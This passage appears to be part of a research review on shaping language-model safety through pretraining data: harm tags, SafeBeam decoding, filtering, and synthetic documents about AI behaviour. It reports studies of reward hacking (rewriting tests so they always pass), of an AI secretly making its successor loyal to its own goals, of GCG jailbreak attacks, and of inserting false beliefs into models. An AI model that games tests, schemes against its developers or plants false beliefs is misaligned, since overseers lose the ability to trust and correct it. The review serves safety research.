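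Tags worked better when they were present from the start. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with tags throughout training and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. It was 0.0023 when they covered what must have been the last tenth. (The paper gives 3.3 billion tokens for this last run, which is the entire training budget and looks like a slip for 330 million.)

Conditional pretraining is close to training on weak labels, because every tag comes from an imperfect classifier. Korbak and colleagues tagged toxic text using Detoxify, a classifier about the same size as their language model. They also used Detoxify to score the results, so their experiment can't show whether the model learned a better concept of toxicity than Detoxify's.

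### Rewriting harmful text and tagging it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined tags with several kinds of machine-written text in a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

To find the harmful pages, the team had GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web text for danger, with 0 as the safest score, and give a short reason for each score. They trained a small classifier on 10,000 labelled examples and had a larger model, Qwen 2.5-7B, score pages with the same instructions. Each page received the higher of the classifier's score and Qwen's, which catches more harmful pages than either score alone but also flags more harmless ones.

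Llama 3.1 8B then rewrote unsafe pages, keeping the facts and adding an explanation of what was wrong or dangerous. One original page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, with a caption and an empty comment section. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains the racism behind it. The original contained no judgement, so the rewriting added an implicit label. The resulting dataset has about 100 billion tokens in styles ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures.

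For the most harmful pages, with scores of 4 or 5, the team generated dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines and explains why. Many speakers had personal names or roles such as student and teacher instead of the labels "User" and "Assistant", which could help a model connect refusal to people in general and not just to one chat format. The team also turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson, which they call moral education data.

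The last change to the data was adding a special token to mark potentially unsafe content. The researchers inserted copies of it at random positions in unsafe segments, equal in number to 5% of the segment's length, and never in safe text. An unsafe page of 1,000 tokens would have about 50 copies.

A well-trained model should therefore assign the tag a probability of about 5% in text it classifies as unsafe, and near zero in text it classifies as safe. If it gives a passage even odds of being unsafe, and no tag has appeared yet, the probability should be about 2.5%. The tag's probability is thus a running estimate of harmfulness that researchers can read without fitting a probe.

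A decoding method called SafeBeam uses this estimate. Like ordinary beam search, it keeps several partial answers and extends each with likely next tokens. It then discards the half of these candidates most likely to produce the tag as the next token, and keeps the most likely answers from the other half. It always discards half, so if every candidate is harmful, it can only choose among the less harmful ones.

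### How well the effects survive further training

Maini and colleagues gave all their models the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusals, and then fine-tuned them on school maths problems. Harmless fine-tuning like this often weakens a model's refusals. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

| Stage | Standard pretraining | Safety pretraining |
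|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 11% |
| After safety post-training | Near zero | Near zero |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 8.4% |

The middle row is approximate. The paper describes these rates as near zero but also reports that maths training nearly quadrupled the standard model's rate, which would put that rate at around 10% before the maths training. Either way, the two models looked similar after safety training but differed greatly after maths training.

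The team also added the parts one at a time and measured attack success after the maths training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| With moral education added | 20.0% |
| With the tag added | About 8% |

Training on only the safest text made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues argue that this happened because the training data had no unsafe examples, so the model never learned how to respond to them. Restricting the corpus also makes it less varied in other ways, and the difference is only five points, so other experiments need to confirm the result.

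Rewritten text lowered the rate the most, by 10.2 points, followed by refusal dialogues at 8.5 and moral education at 5.1, although the paper credits moral education with the largest gain. Moral education might have contributed more if the researchers had added it before the refusal dialogues, which cover the same requests.

The final drop in attack success, from 20% to about 8%, is the hardest to interpret because it seems to depend on SafeBeam as well as the tag. It would then combine a change in what the model learned with a change in how it chooses its words. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only in post-training, after standard pretraining, attack success was about 30%. But the model with the pretraining tag matched the full system's rate, so it was probably trained on the rewritten text too. The timing of the tag may therefore explain only part of the difference.

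The refusal dialogues are the most relevant part for the hypothesis. Adding them was a crude version of the dose experiment described earlier, with one dose and no control for the amount of text. It made refusals more durable under the same post-training, as we would expect if exposure makes a trait easier to bring out. But the post-training labels were ordinary safety data, so this did not test whether the model could outperform a weak supervisor.

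### When to introduce the changes

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same datasets to test four schedules. Each 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 600 billion tokens, starting with safe-only text and switching at a set point to the mix with rewritten pages, refusals and tags. They also repeated the schedules without the tags.

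| Start of the interventions | Safe-only text first | Text with interventions | Average score on capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 600 billion tokens | 37.2% |
| 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7% |
| 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6% |
| 100% | 600 billion | None | 36.1% |

The best time to start the interventions depended on the decoding method. With ordinary decoding, base models were safest when the interventions began 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and least safe when trained only on safe text. Starting at 20% or 60% was also best after post-training, and starting at 20% was best after maths fine-tuning. With SafeBeam, starting from the beginning was best at all three stages.

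The result was different for attacks with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the other two when SafeBeam was used, but the schedule made no noticeable difference with ordinary decoding.

Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and harmful text, and that more training with the tag strengthens it. They also suggest that ordinary decoding works better when a model learns general language first, because safety training can then build on stable concepts. Both explanations are guesses, and the GCG result fits the first one poorly.

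The amount of safety text also varied with the start, so the experiment changed amount and timing together. Amount alone can't explain the results with ordinary decoding, because the model trained on the most safety text was not the safest. Any regression of PGR on prevalence could therefore mislead, since two corpora with equal amounts of text about harm could produce different models if that text comes at different points in training.

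### What filtering removes

The poor results of safe-only training suggest that a model learns to recognize harm partly by comparing harmful text with safe text. If filtering removes most abusive text, the model has fewer chances to learn how abuse differs from a heated argument. Tagging keeps both kinds of text and labels which is which.

Li and colleagues, who added text from the forum 4chan to a clean corpus, offer an account of how a rare concept might suffer. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept *P* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

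$$\mathcal{E}_P = \max_{Q \neq P} |\mathbf{v}_P \cdot \mathbf{v}_Q|$$

where each **v** is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement of 0 means that researchers can push activations along **v**_P without moving them along any other concept's direction. At values near 1, suppressing toxicity would also suppress something else.

Researchers trained tiny transformers to represent 12 features in four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement has an entanglement of about 0.43, and features with plenty of training data ended up at around 0.8. A feature with little data was more entangled, but its entanglement fell towards that of the others as the researchers added more data for it. If toxicity behaves the same way in a language model, filtering out toxic text would leave toxicity entangled with concepts that are more common in the data.

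Their larger models fit this account. The table shows average toxicity on two sets of prompts, scored from 0 to 100, where lower is better. Steering means pushing activations away from the toxicity direction during generation. Preference training used UltraFeedback, a general dataset of better and worse answers.

| Pretraining text | Later method | Toxigen | Real Toxicity Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
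| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 |
| Clean | Preference training | 38.86 | 29.67 |
| Tagged with a toxicity score | Prompt with a score of 0 | 22.02 | 28.32 |
| Tagged in words as toxic or not | Prompt that announces a non-toxic post | 18.99 | 30.09 |
| 10% from 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 |
| 10% from 4chan | Weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| 10% from 4chan | Preference training | 27.45 | 13.02 |

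The 4chan model was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with medium steering, and it lost less of its general ability to predict text. The benefit of 4chan text peaked when it made up about 10% of the corpus. Above that share, steered models became more toxic again but remained less toxic than the steered clean model.

The comparison with tagging is less clear than Li and colleagues suggest. Tags did much better than an ordinary request to be respectful on Toxigen, even for the 4chan model (29.07 with that request), but worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (24.84). The tagging methods also added no toxic text to the corpus, so if it was already fairly clean, few examples had the "toxic" tag. A model trained on 10% 4chan text with tags would be a better test of whether the two approaches compete or complement each other.

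### Why filtering works better for dangerous facts

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about filtering. They wanted open models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons, because anyone who can download a model can fine-tune away its refusals. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on related topics.

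Their filter first searched each document for a list of technical terms. The strictest version deleted every document with at least two of them, or 8.42% of the main corpus. For the last stage of training, a more careful version sent such documents to a classifier, which kept about half of them. All the filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did badly on questions about the removed material but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards could withstand.

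These results are compatible with those on toxicity because the two filters remove different things. A model learns an obscure laboratory technique from the documents that describe it and has few other sources for it, as with the trivia that Kandpal and colleagues removed from a web corpus. Insults consist of common words and familiar ideas, so a model can produce them even if a filter removes most examples. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without any unsafe images still sometimes produce them, apparently by combining elements of safe ones.

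O'Brien and colleagues also had a different aim. They wanted a model that lacked the knowledge to answer, but a model that avoids abuse has to recognise it, so the same lack of knowledge would be harmful.

Filtering out dangerous information is also a limited safeguard, because the filtered models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example in search results. To decline a request to misuse it, a model needs a concept of harm, which it has to learn from text that the filter left in. A filter based on technical terms may remove some of that text, because an article that argues against weapons research uses the same terms as one that describes it. A developer could instead remove the technical details and keep or rewrite the discussion of why they are dangerous.

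Commercial filters don't always make this distinction. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) reports that pretraining filters most often target hateful or toxic text and explicit sexual content. Experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that removing toxic text, at least, has a drawback.

Reflection AI used a narrower filter for Beam, an open production model with 501 billion parameters. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company removed sexual content and redacted sensitive personal data from the corpus, but left filters for other specific harms to future models. Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Because Reflection AI also gave Beam extensive safety post-training, we can infer almost nothing about the filter's effect from these figures.

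Developers can also filter text about AI systems themselves, which changes what a model learns about its own role rather than about harm.

### What this implies for weak labels

None of these studies trained its models on weak labels, so none reports a PGR. Their results on representations and later training allow only indirect conclusions about what weak labels can bring out.

Explicit tags seem to make harm easier to read from a model's activations. Sam and colleagues fitted linear probes to separate safe from unsafe web text, and the probes did better when the interventions began earlier. The effect was slight without tags and stronger with them. But the probes' labels came from GPT-4o-mini, using the same kind of safety scores that decided where the tags went, so training with tags already involved almost the same classification. A fairer test would use human judgements, or a kind of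 harm that the tags didn't cover.

The model trained with tags from the start separated harmful from harmless text best, but with ordinary decoding it was less safe than models whose tags were introduced later. Its advantage appeared when SafeBeam explicitly used the tag. Tagging may therefore give a model a clear concept of harm that it doesn't use by default. Weak labels might be enough to activate that concept, as SafeBeam does, but nobody has tested this.

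Li and colleagues' preference training on UltraFeedback comes closest to testing the second link of the hypothesis. UltraFeedback rates the general quality of answers, so it gives only indirect guidance about toxicity. The training lowered the clean model's Toxigen score by 2.5 points and the 4chan model's by 22. The 4chan model had more room to improve because it started out more toxic, but it also ended up much less toxic than the clean one. We would expect this if exposure makes a concept more salient and salience helps a model learn from vague supervision. However, this is one result with a model of about a billion parameters, and the training involved no supervisor whose mistakes the model could have copied.

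Tags teach the model the classifier's idea of harm, including its errors, such as treating any mention of a violent subject as unsafe. If a weak supervisor makes the same errors, the tags will have made those errors easier for the model to learn. A probe trained on the classifier's labels would then show harm as more salient, while PGR would stay the same or fall.

Maini and colleagues have published their model and much of their data, so researchers could test this fairly easily. They would train a tagged and an untagged model on identical weak labels for harmful requests, then compare both with human judgements. Half of the test requests should be ones that the tagging classifier gets wrong. If the tagged model does better than the untagged one on requests the classifier gets right, but worse on those it gets wrong, the tags have made the classifier's concept of harm more salient than people's.

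## Synthetic documents about how an AI should behave

Tagging and rewriting apply to harmful text already in the corpus. The corpus may contain almost no text about a given norm for AI assistants, but a language model can write as much such text as a developer wants. Adding these documents makes the norm common in the training data before the model is trained on any labels. If such norms are hard to bring out because they are rare, adding the documents should help.

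Most of the documents describe behaviour without demonstrating it. For example, an invented news article might report that a company's assistant declined to recommend a dose and sent the user to a pharmacist. The article contains no dialogue to imitate, so it can affect a model's answers only if the model applies what it learned about assistants when it responds as one. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning because the relevant fact is in the training text, not in the prompt.

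### Writing the documents

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed pipeline. The researchers used it to make finished chat models treat false claims as true, such as the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F, but the steps would be the same for a norm.

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the fact is true, including its background and consequences.
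2. Have a language model list types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and then ideas for specific documents of each type.
3. Have it write each document, criticise the draft and revise it.
4. Put a marker at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. Train the model to predict every token of the mixture except the markers.

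Slocum and colleagues usually generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long. This cost about $80 with one commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one.

A model learns to use a fact better from varied documents than from paraphrases of one description. When the researchers asked about a fact directly, 40,000 paraphrases worked about as well as 40,000 varied documents. But the varied documents did much better on tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as estimating what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. An assistant likewise has to apply its norms and not just repeat them, since users seldom ask what they are.

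Varying the credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect. This is a little surprising under the persona account of Joshi and colleagues, in which a model learns about truth by grouping reliable sources. But these documents all supported the same fact, so there was no conflict between sources to resolve.

### Pretraining on accounts of well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added such documents to pretraining itself. They were concerned that the web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns how AI systems behave from this text may behave the same way when a prompt describes it as an AI system.

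They tested this with 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety and the other 1,503 from a textbook on the subject.

For each article question, language models wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action and explains why it rejected the alternative. They wrote a similar number in which the AI takes the misaligned action. The documents included research papers, lecture transcripts and plot summaries. The textbook questions had no matching documents, so they served as a held-out test.

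The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Synthetic documents added about 1% more tokens to each stage. If an ordinary document has 1,000 tokens, roughly one document in 75 was about an AI making a choice of this kind. At that share, learning the rare norm from the earlier calculation would save about 0.13 bits per document on average instead of 0.0001.

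The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after post-training, measured with a prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant. "At the very end" means training on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half of them synthetic.

| Training text | Article questions | Held-out questions | Article questions after post-training |
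|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Aligned documents in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 14% |
| Aligned documents at the very end | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned documents in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 42% |
| Misaligned documents at the very end | 74% | 68% | 43% |

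Aligned documents lowered the rate far more than filtering did, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions. Combining the two lowered the base model's rate only slightly further, to 4% on both sets.

Filtering alone still had a clear effect, which suggests that ordinary web text leads a model to predict that AI systems will behave badly. But the keyword filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents, including a news story about a public discussion of military AI. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged text by repeating documents from the rest of the corpus, so the filtered model also missed a lot of harmless writing about technology. We can't tell how much that loss contributed to the effect.

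The misaligned documents seemed to have little effect when they were included throughout training, since 51% is about what a model would score by guessing and the held-out score did not change. But documents of the same kind had a large effect on both sets of questions when they were added late in training. The researchers have no clear explanation for the difference.

Timing also mattered for the aligned documents. The late versions used about a tenth as much synthetic text and changed the base model more. Developers can therefore experiment on an existing base model without repeating pretraining. The result also complicates the hypothesis, because a concept's share of the whole corpus does not fully describe a model's exposure to it. Some of the benefit of late documents disappeared in post-training. The model trained on aligned documents only in midtraining went from 6% to 14%, while the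 model trained on them throughout stayed at 9%.

The documents modestly reduced capability. After post-training, the average score on seven standard tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 45% with aligned documents throughout, and 47% with aligned documents only in midtraining or at the very end. The largest drops were in physical common sense (from 66% to 55%) and easy science questions (from 85% to 74%), both in the model with aligned documents throughout. Because each model was trained only once, random variation between runs could explain part of the loss.

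### How much the test can show

For each article question, the model had been trained on thousands of accounts of an AI facing much the same choice, which is close to training on the answers. Testing on held-out questions only partly addresses this problem. One model wrote both sets of questions from texts about similar risks, so the held-out questions are mostly new examples of the same dilemmas.

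The closeness of the match seems to matter. Tice and colleagues also rewrote public-domain novels to include a kind and dependable AI, such as a companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked much less well than the synthetic documents used in midtraining, even though they contained more tokens (881 million compared with 500 million). The researchers suggest that most of the words in a story describe plot and scenery, and that a model of this size may not generalise from a friendly companion to a decision about its own shutdown. As with the word "sun" in the poem experiment, a large amount of text may do little if nothing connects it to the judgement the model has to make.

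Another set of 28,872 stories came closer to teaching a written specification. In each story, one character, often not the main one, acted on principles from a list describing good AI behaviour. The stories referred to this character by a placeholder name instead of "AI". A model trained on them chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model when the prompt gave it that name. But the researchers had also filtered this model's corpus, and filtering alone reduces misaligned actions, so the stories may have contributed little.

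The two-choice format makes the test easy in another way. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when prompted to be helpful and harmless, and 99% of the time when asked what a misaligned AI would choose. A strong model can therefore easily identify the right answer, and the test measures which answer a model predicts an AI assistant would give. It does not show what the model would do in a long task with real tools. It also concerns deception and seeking power, which are different from refusing a user's harmful request.

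A model can also get a low score without this kind of synthetic document. OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model of similar size, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same prompt.

The change in expectations survived further training on 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions. But when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining mix consistently helped. After this fine-tuning, one model trained on the aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked how it would rule the world.

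### How deeply inserted facts hold

Developers can also train a finished model on synthetic documents, a method called synthetic document fine-tuning. This takes little enough compute to allow many more experiments. Slocum and colleagues used it to test whether a model treats an inserted fact like one it learned in pretraining. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true.

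They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The results depended heavily on how plausible each fact was.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Held up, and no probe could tell it from a true fact |
| Event before the data ends | A golfer rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022 | Held up, and probes failed to detect three out of five |
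| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held up, but probes could detect it |
| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed when challenged |

(The probe results in the table come from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.)

In one of the challenges, the model was told in the prompt that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and was asked to answer from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the fact over four turns. Models that had the false fact only in their prompt often gave it up when challenged, but models trained on documents usually did not. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

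The probability the original model gave to a false answer predicted fairly well whether training would succeed, with an *r*² of about 0.6 on most measures. The model typically learned the more plausible facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), but needed more for the obvious errors.

This suggests that a norm that is merely missing from pretraining text may be easier to insert than one the text contradicts. For example, older text probably doesn't include the rule that an assistant explains how locks work but won't help open a particular one, but nothing in that text contradicts the rule. In this respect, the rule is more like a recent event than a false law of gravity. A norm that conflicts with most of what people have written about good conduct might be much harder to insert. This is an inference, since Slocum and colleagues tested only facts and list norms as a subject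 for later work.

Results on political views are a closer comparison for norms. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) trained models on liberal and conservative conversations. The models' views shifted less on questions further from the training subjects, although the shift still affected a separate task that tested for gender bias. Documents that state a norm for medical advice might therefore influence legal advice less than medical advice.

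Inserting a belief can also change other beliefs that should stay the same. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a three-billion-parameter model changed related beliefs in the expected direction but also changed unrelated ones. An eight-billion-parameter model left unrelated beliefs unchanged more reliably but did not always update the related ones.

What these experiments measure is also debatable. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* argues that models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than clear-cut beliefs, so a study is useful only to the extent that it measures the tendency that matters. For a norm, that tendency is whether the model follows it, since an assistant could defend a norm in debate and still break it in practice.

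### Salience without being asked

Fine-tuning on documents can make a fact salient, so that the model keeps bringing it up. After training on documents about a drug for ALS, a motor neuron disease, a model mentioned the drug when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. It was about equally likely to name the subject of the documents when researchers asked what true information it had recently learned and when they asked what false information it had learned. This suggests that the subject was salient whether or not the model treated the information as true.

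The pipeline includes web pages and markers to reduce this effect. They almost eliminated the model's ability to name what it had been trained on, with little effect on how firmly it held the fact. The same documents can therefore produce a well-established fact with high or low salience, depending on the other text in training, which supports the first link of the hypothesis. But much of the effect seems to come from training on a single narrow subject, so it may be weaker when the documents make up 1% of a large corpus.

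Making a norm depend on its context can make a model more likely to abandon it when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model on 200 to 500 documents about each fact, with that fact in the prompt, so that the model would learn to accept whatever facts the prompt contained. This worked better than prompting a model without this training, but the model gave up the facts more easily in an argument than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. A company that puts its refusal policy in the prompt may have the same problem with persistent users.

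### Documents about reward hacking

Changing what a model has read about its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied this using two sets of documents about reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting a test so that it always passes. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described Claude as never doing it, but neither contained a demonstration.

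The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat. In the largest model, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a Claude Haiku base model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The first set did not increase reward hacking in one of the other models, and the second set did not reduce it in another.

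The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the difference came from what the documents claimed, which a keyword count would have missed. Even the documents in which Claude never cheats made the largest model reason about its reward more often (2.2% of the time, up from 0.5%). Hu and colleagues attribute this to passages saying that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. Text that states a norm may therefore also make a model more likely to think about what the norm forbids.

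Realistic post-training removed most of the worst effects, including attempts to overwrite tests, which were already very rare. Some smaller effects remained, such as slightly more flattery of users' political views. The researchers call the work preliminary and note that they used an unusually large amount of text, 92 million tokens in one set and 150 million in the other. The documents also made the models somewhat less capable.

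### Facts before their implications

A norm can affect a model's behaviour only if the model draws consequences from it, and the order of the training text can determine whether the model learns to do this. In *How do language models generalize to implications of facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt trained OLMo-7B on sentences like "John Doe lives in Tokyo". The model could then infer that people in John Doe's city speak Japanese, which no training sentence contained.

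Their explanation is that training stores the new fact in the weights of some components, and other components have to retrieve it and turn it into an answer. The model learns to retrieve and use facts during pretraining, when it comes across a consequence of something it already knows. If it reads about the language of John Doe's city before it knows where he lives, there is nothing to retrieve, and it can only memorise the sentence. This predicts that facts have to come before their implications. When Feng and colleagues taught the model a new kind of implication, it failed to generalise if all the facts came after their implications.

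A developer who wants to teach a model a norm should therefore probably state the norm first and then show its consequences. An early document might say that an assistant puts a user's safety above convenience, and later ones might describe the assistant declining to recommend a dose. If the cases came first, the model could memorise them and the principle separately, and then fail to apply the principle to a new case.

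The success of late documents in Tice and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. By the end of pretraining, a model has read many descriptions of people and what they went on to do, so it may already be able to infer a character's actions from the character's principles. Many of the synthetic documents also gave the reason and the action together. Order should matter most for norms whose consequences are unlike anything in ordinary text. But the experiment on order used 20 cities and 20 invented names, and nobody seems to have repeated it with norms.

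### From expectations to labels

In the combination account, refusal depends on the concepts of harm, a request and a responsible role. Documents about AI behaviour mainly change the last of these, by giving the model a clearer idea of what an assistant would do. The second link of the hypothesis also requires that the same labels have a greater effect once the model has this clearer idea.

Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same post-training, so we can roughly compare its effect on each. With a prompt that only described the model as an AI assistant, post-training lowered the ordinary model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 41%. For the model that read aligned documents throughout pretraining, the rate rose from 9% to 12%. The documents gave that model a much better starting point, but the labels did not improve it further. The researchers attribute this to the safety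 examples in post-training, which covered misuse and toxic language instead of deception or power.

The three models trained on misaligned documents improved far more, by 20 to 26 percentage points. They had more room to improve, but that can't fully explain the difference. The model trained on these documents throughout started at 51%, only slightly above the ordinary model, and fell to 27%. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a model trained on abusive forum posts responded better to later training against toxicity. Perhaps any text that clearly depicts a trait, even by its absence, makes the trait easier for later training to change. These results come from single runs, though, and the question format changed slightly between the two measurements.

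One experiment by Hu and colleagues is closer to weak supervision because it used a flawed reward. They started with models trained on one of the two sets of documents, trained them to be helpful until they showed almost no reward-seeking, and then trained them in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All the models cheated more afterwards, but those trained on documents describing Claude as a reward hacker reasoned about reward considerably more often. The documents had changed what the models learned from the same flawed reward, even though they had almost no visible effect on behaviour beforehand.

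That result concerns an unwanted trait and a reward that encouraged it. Aligned documents might work the same way for wanted traits, so that a student interprets ambiguous labels as a sign of honesty or care and corrects more of its supervisor's mistakes. Or they might make the student give good answers whatever the labels are. None of these experiments had a weak supervisor and a ceiling, so they can't distinguish these two effects. The dose experiment described earlier could, if researchers also recorded each model's answers before it saw any labels and counted only the improvement from the labels.
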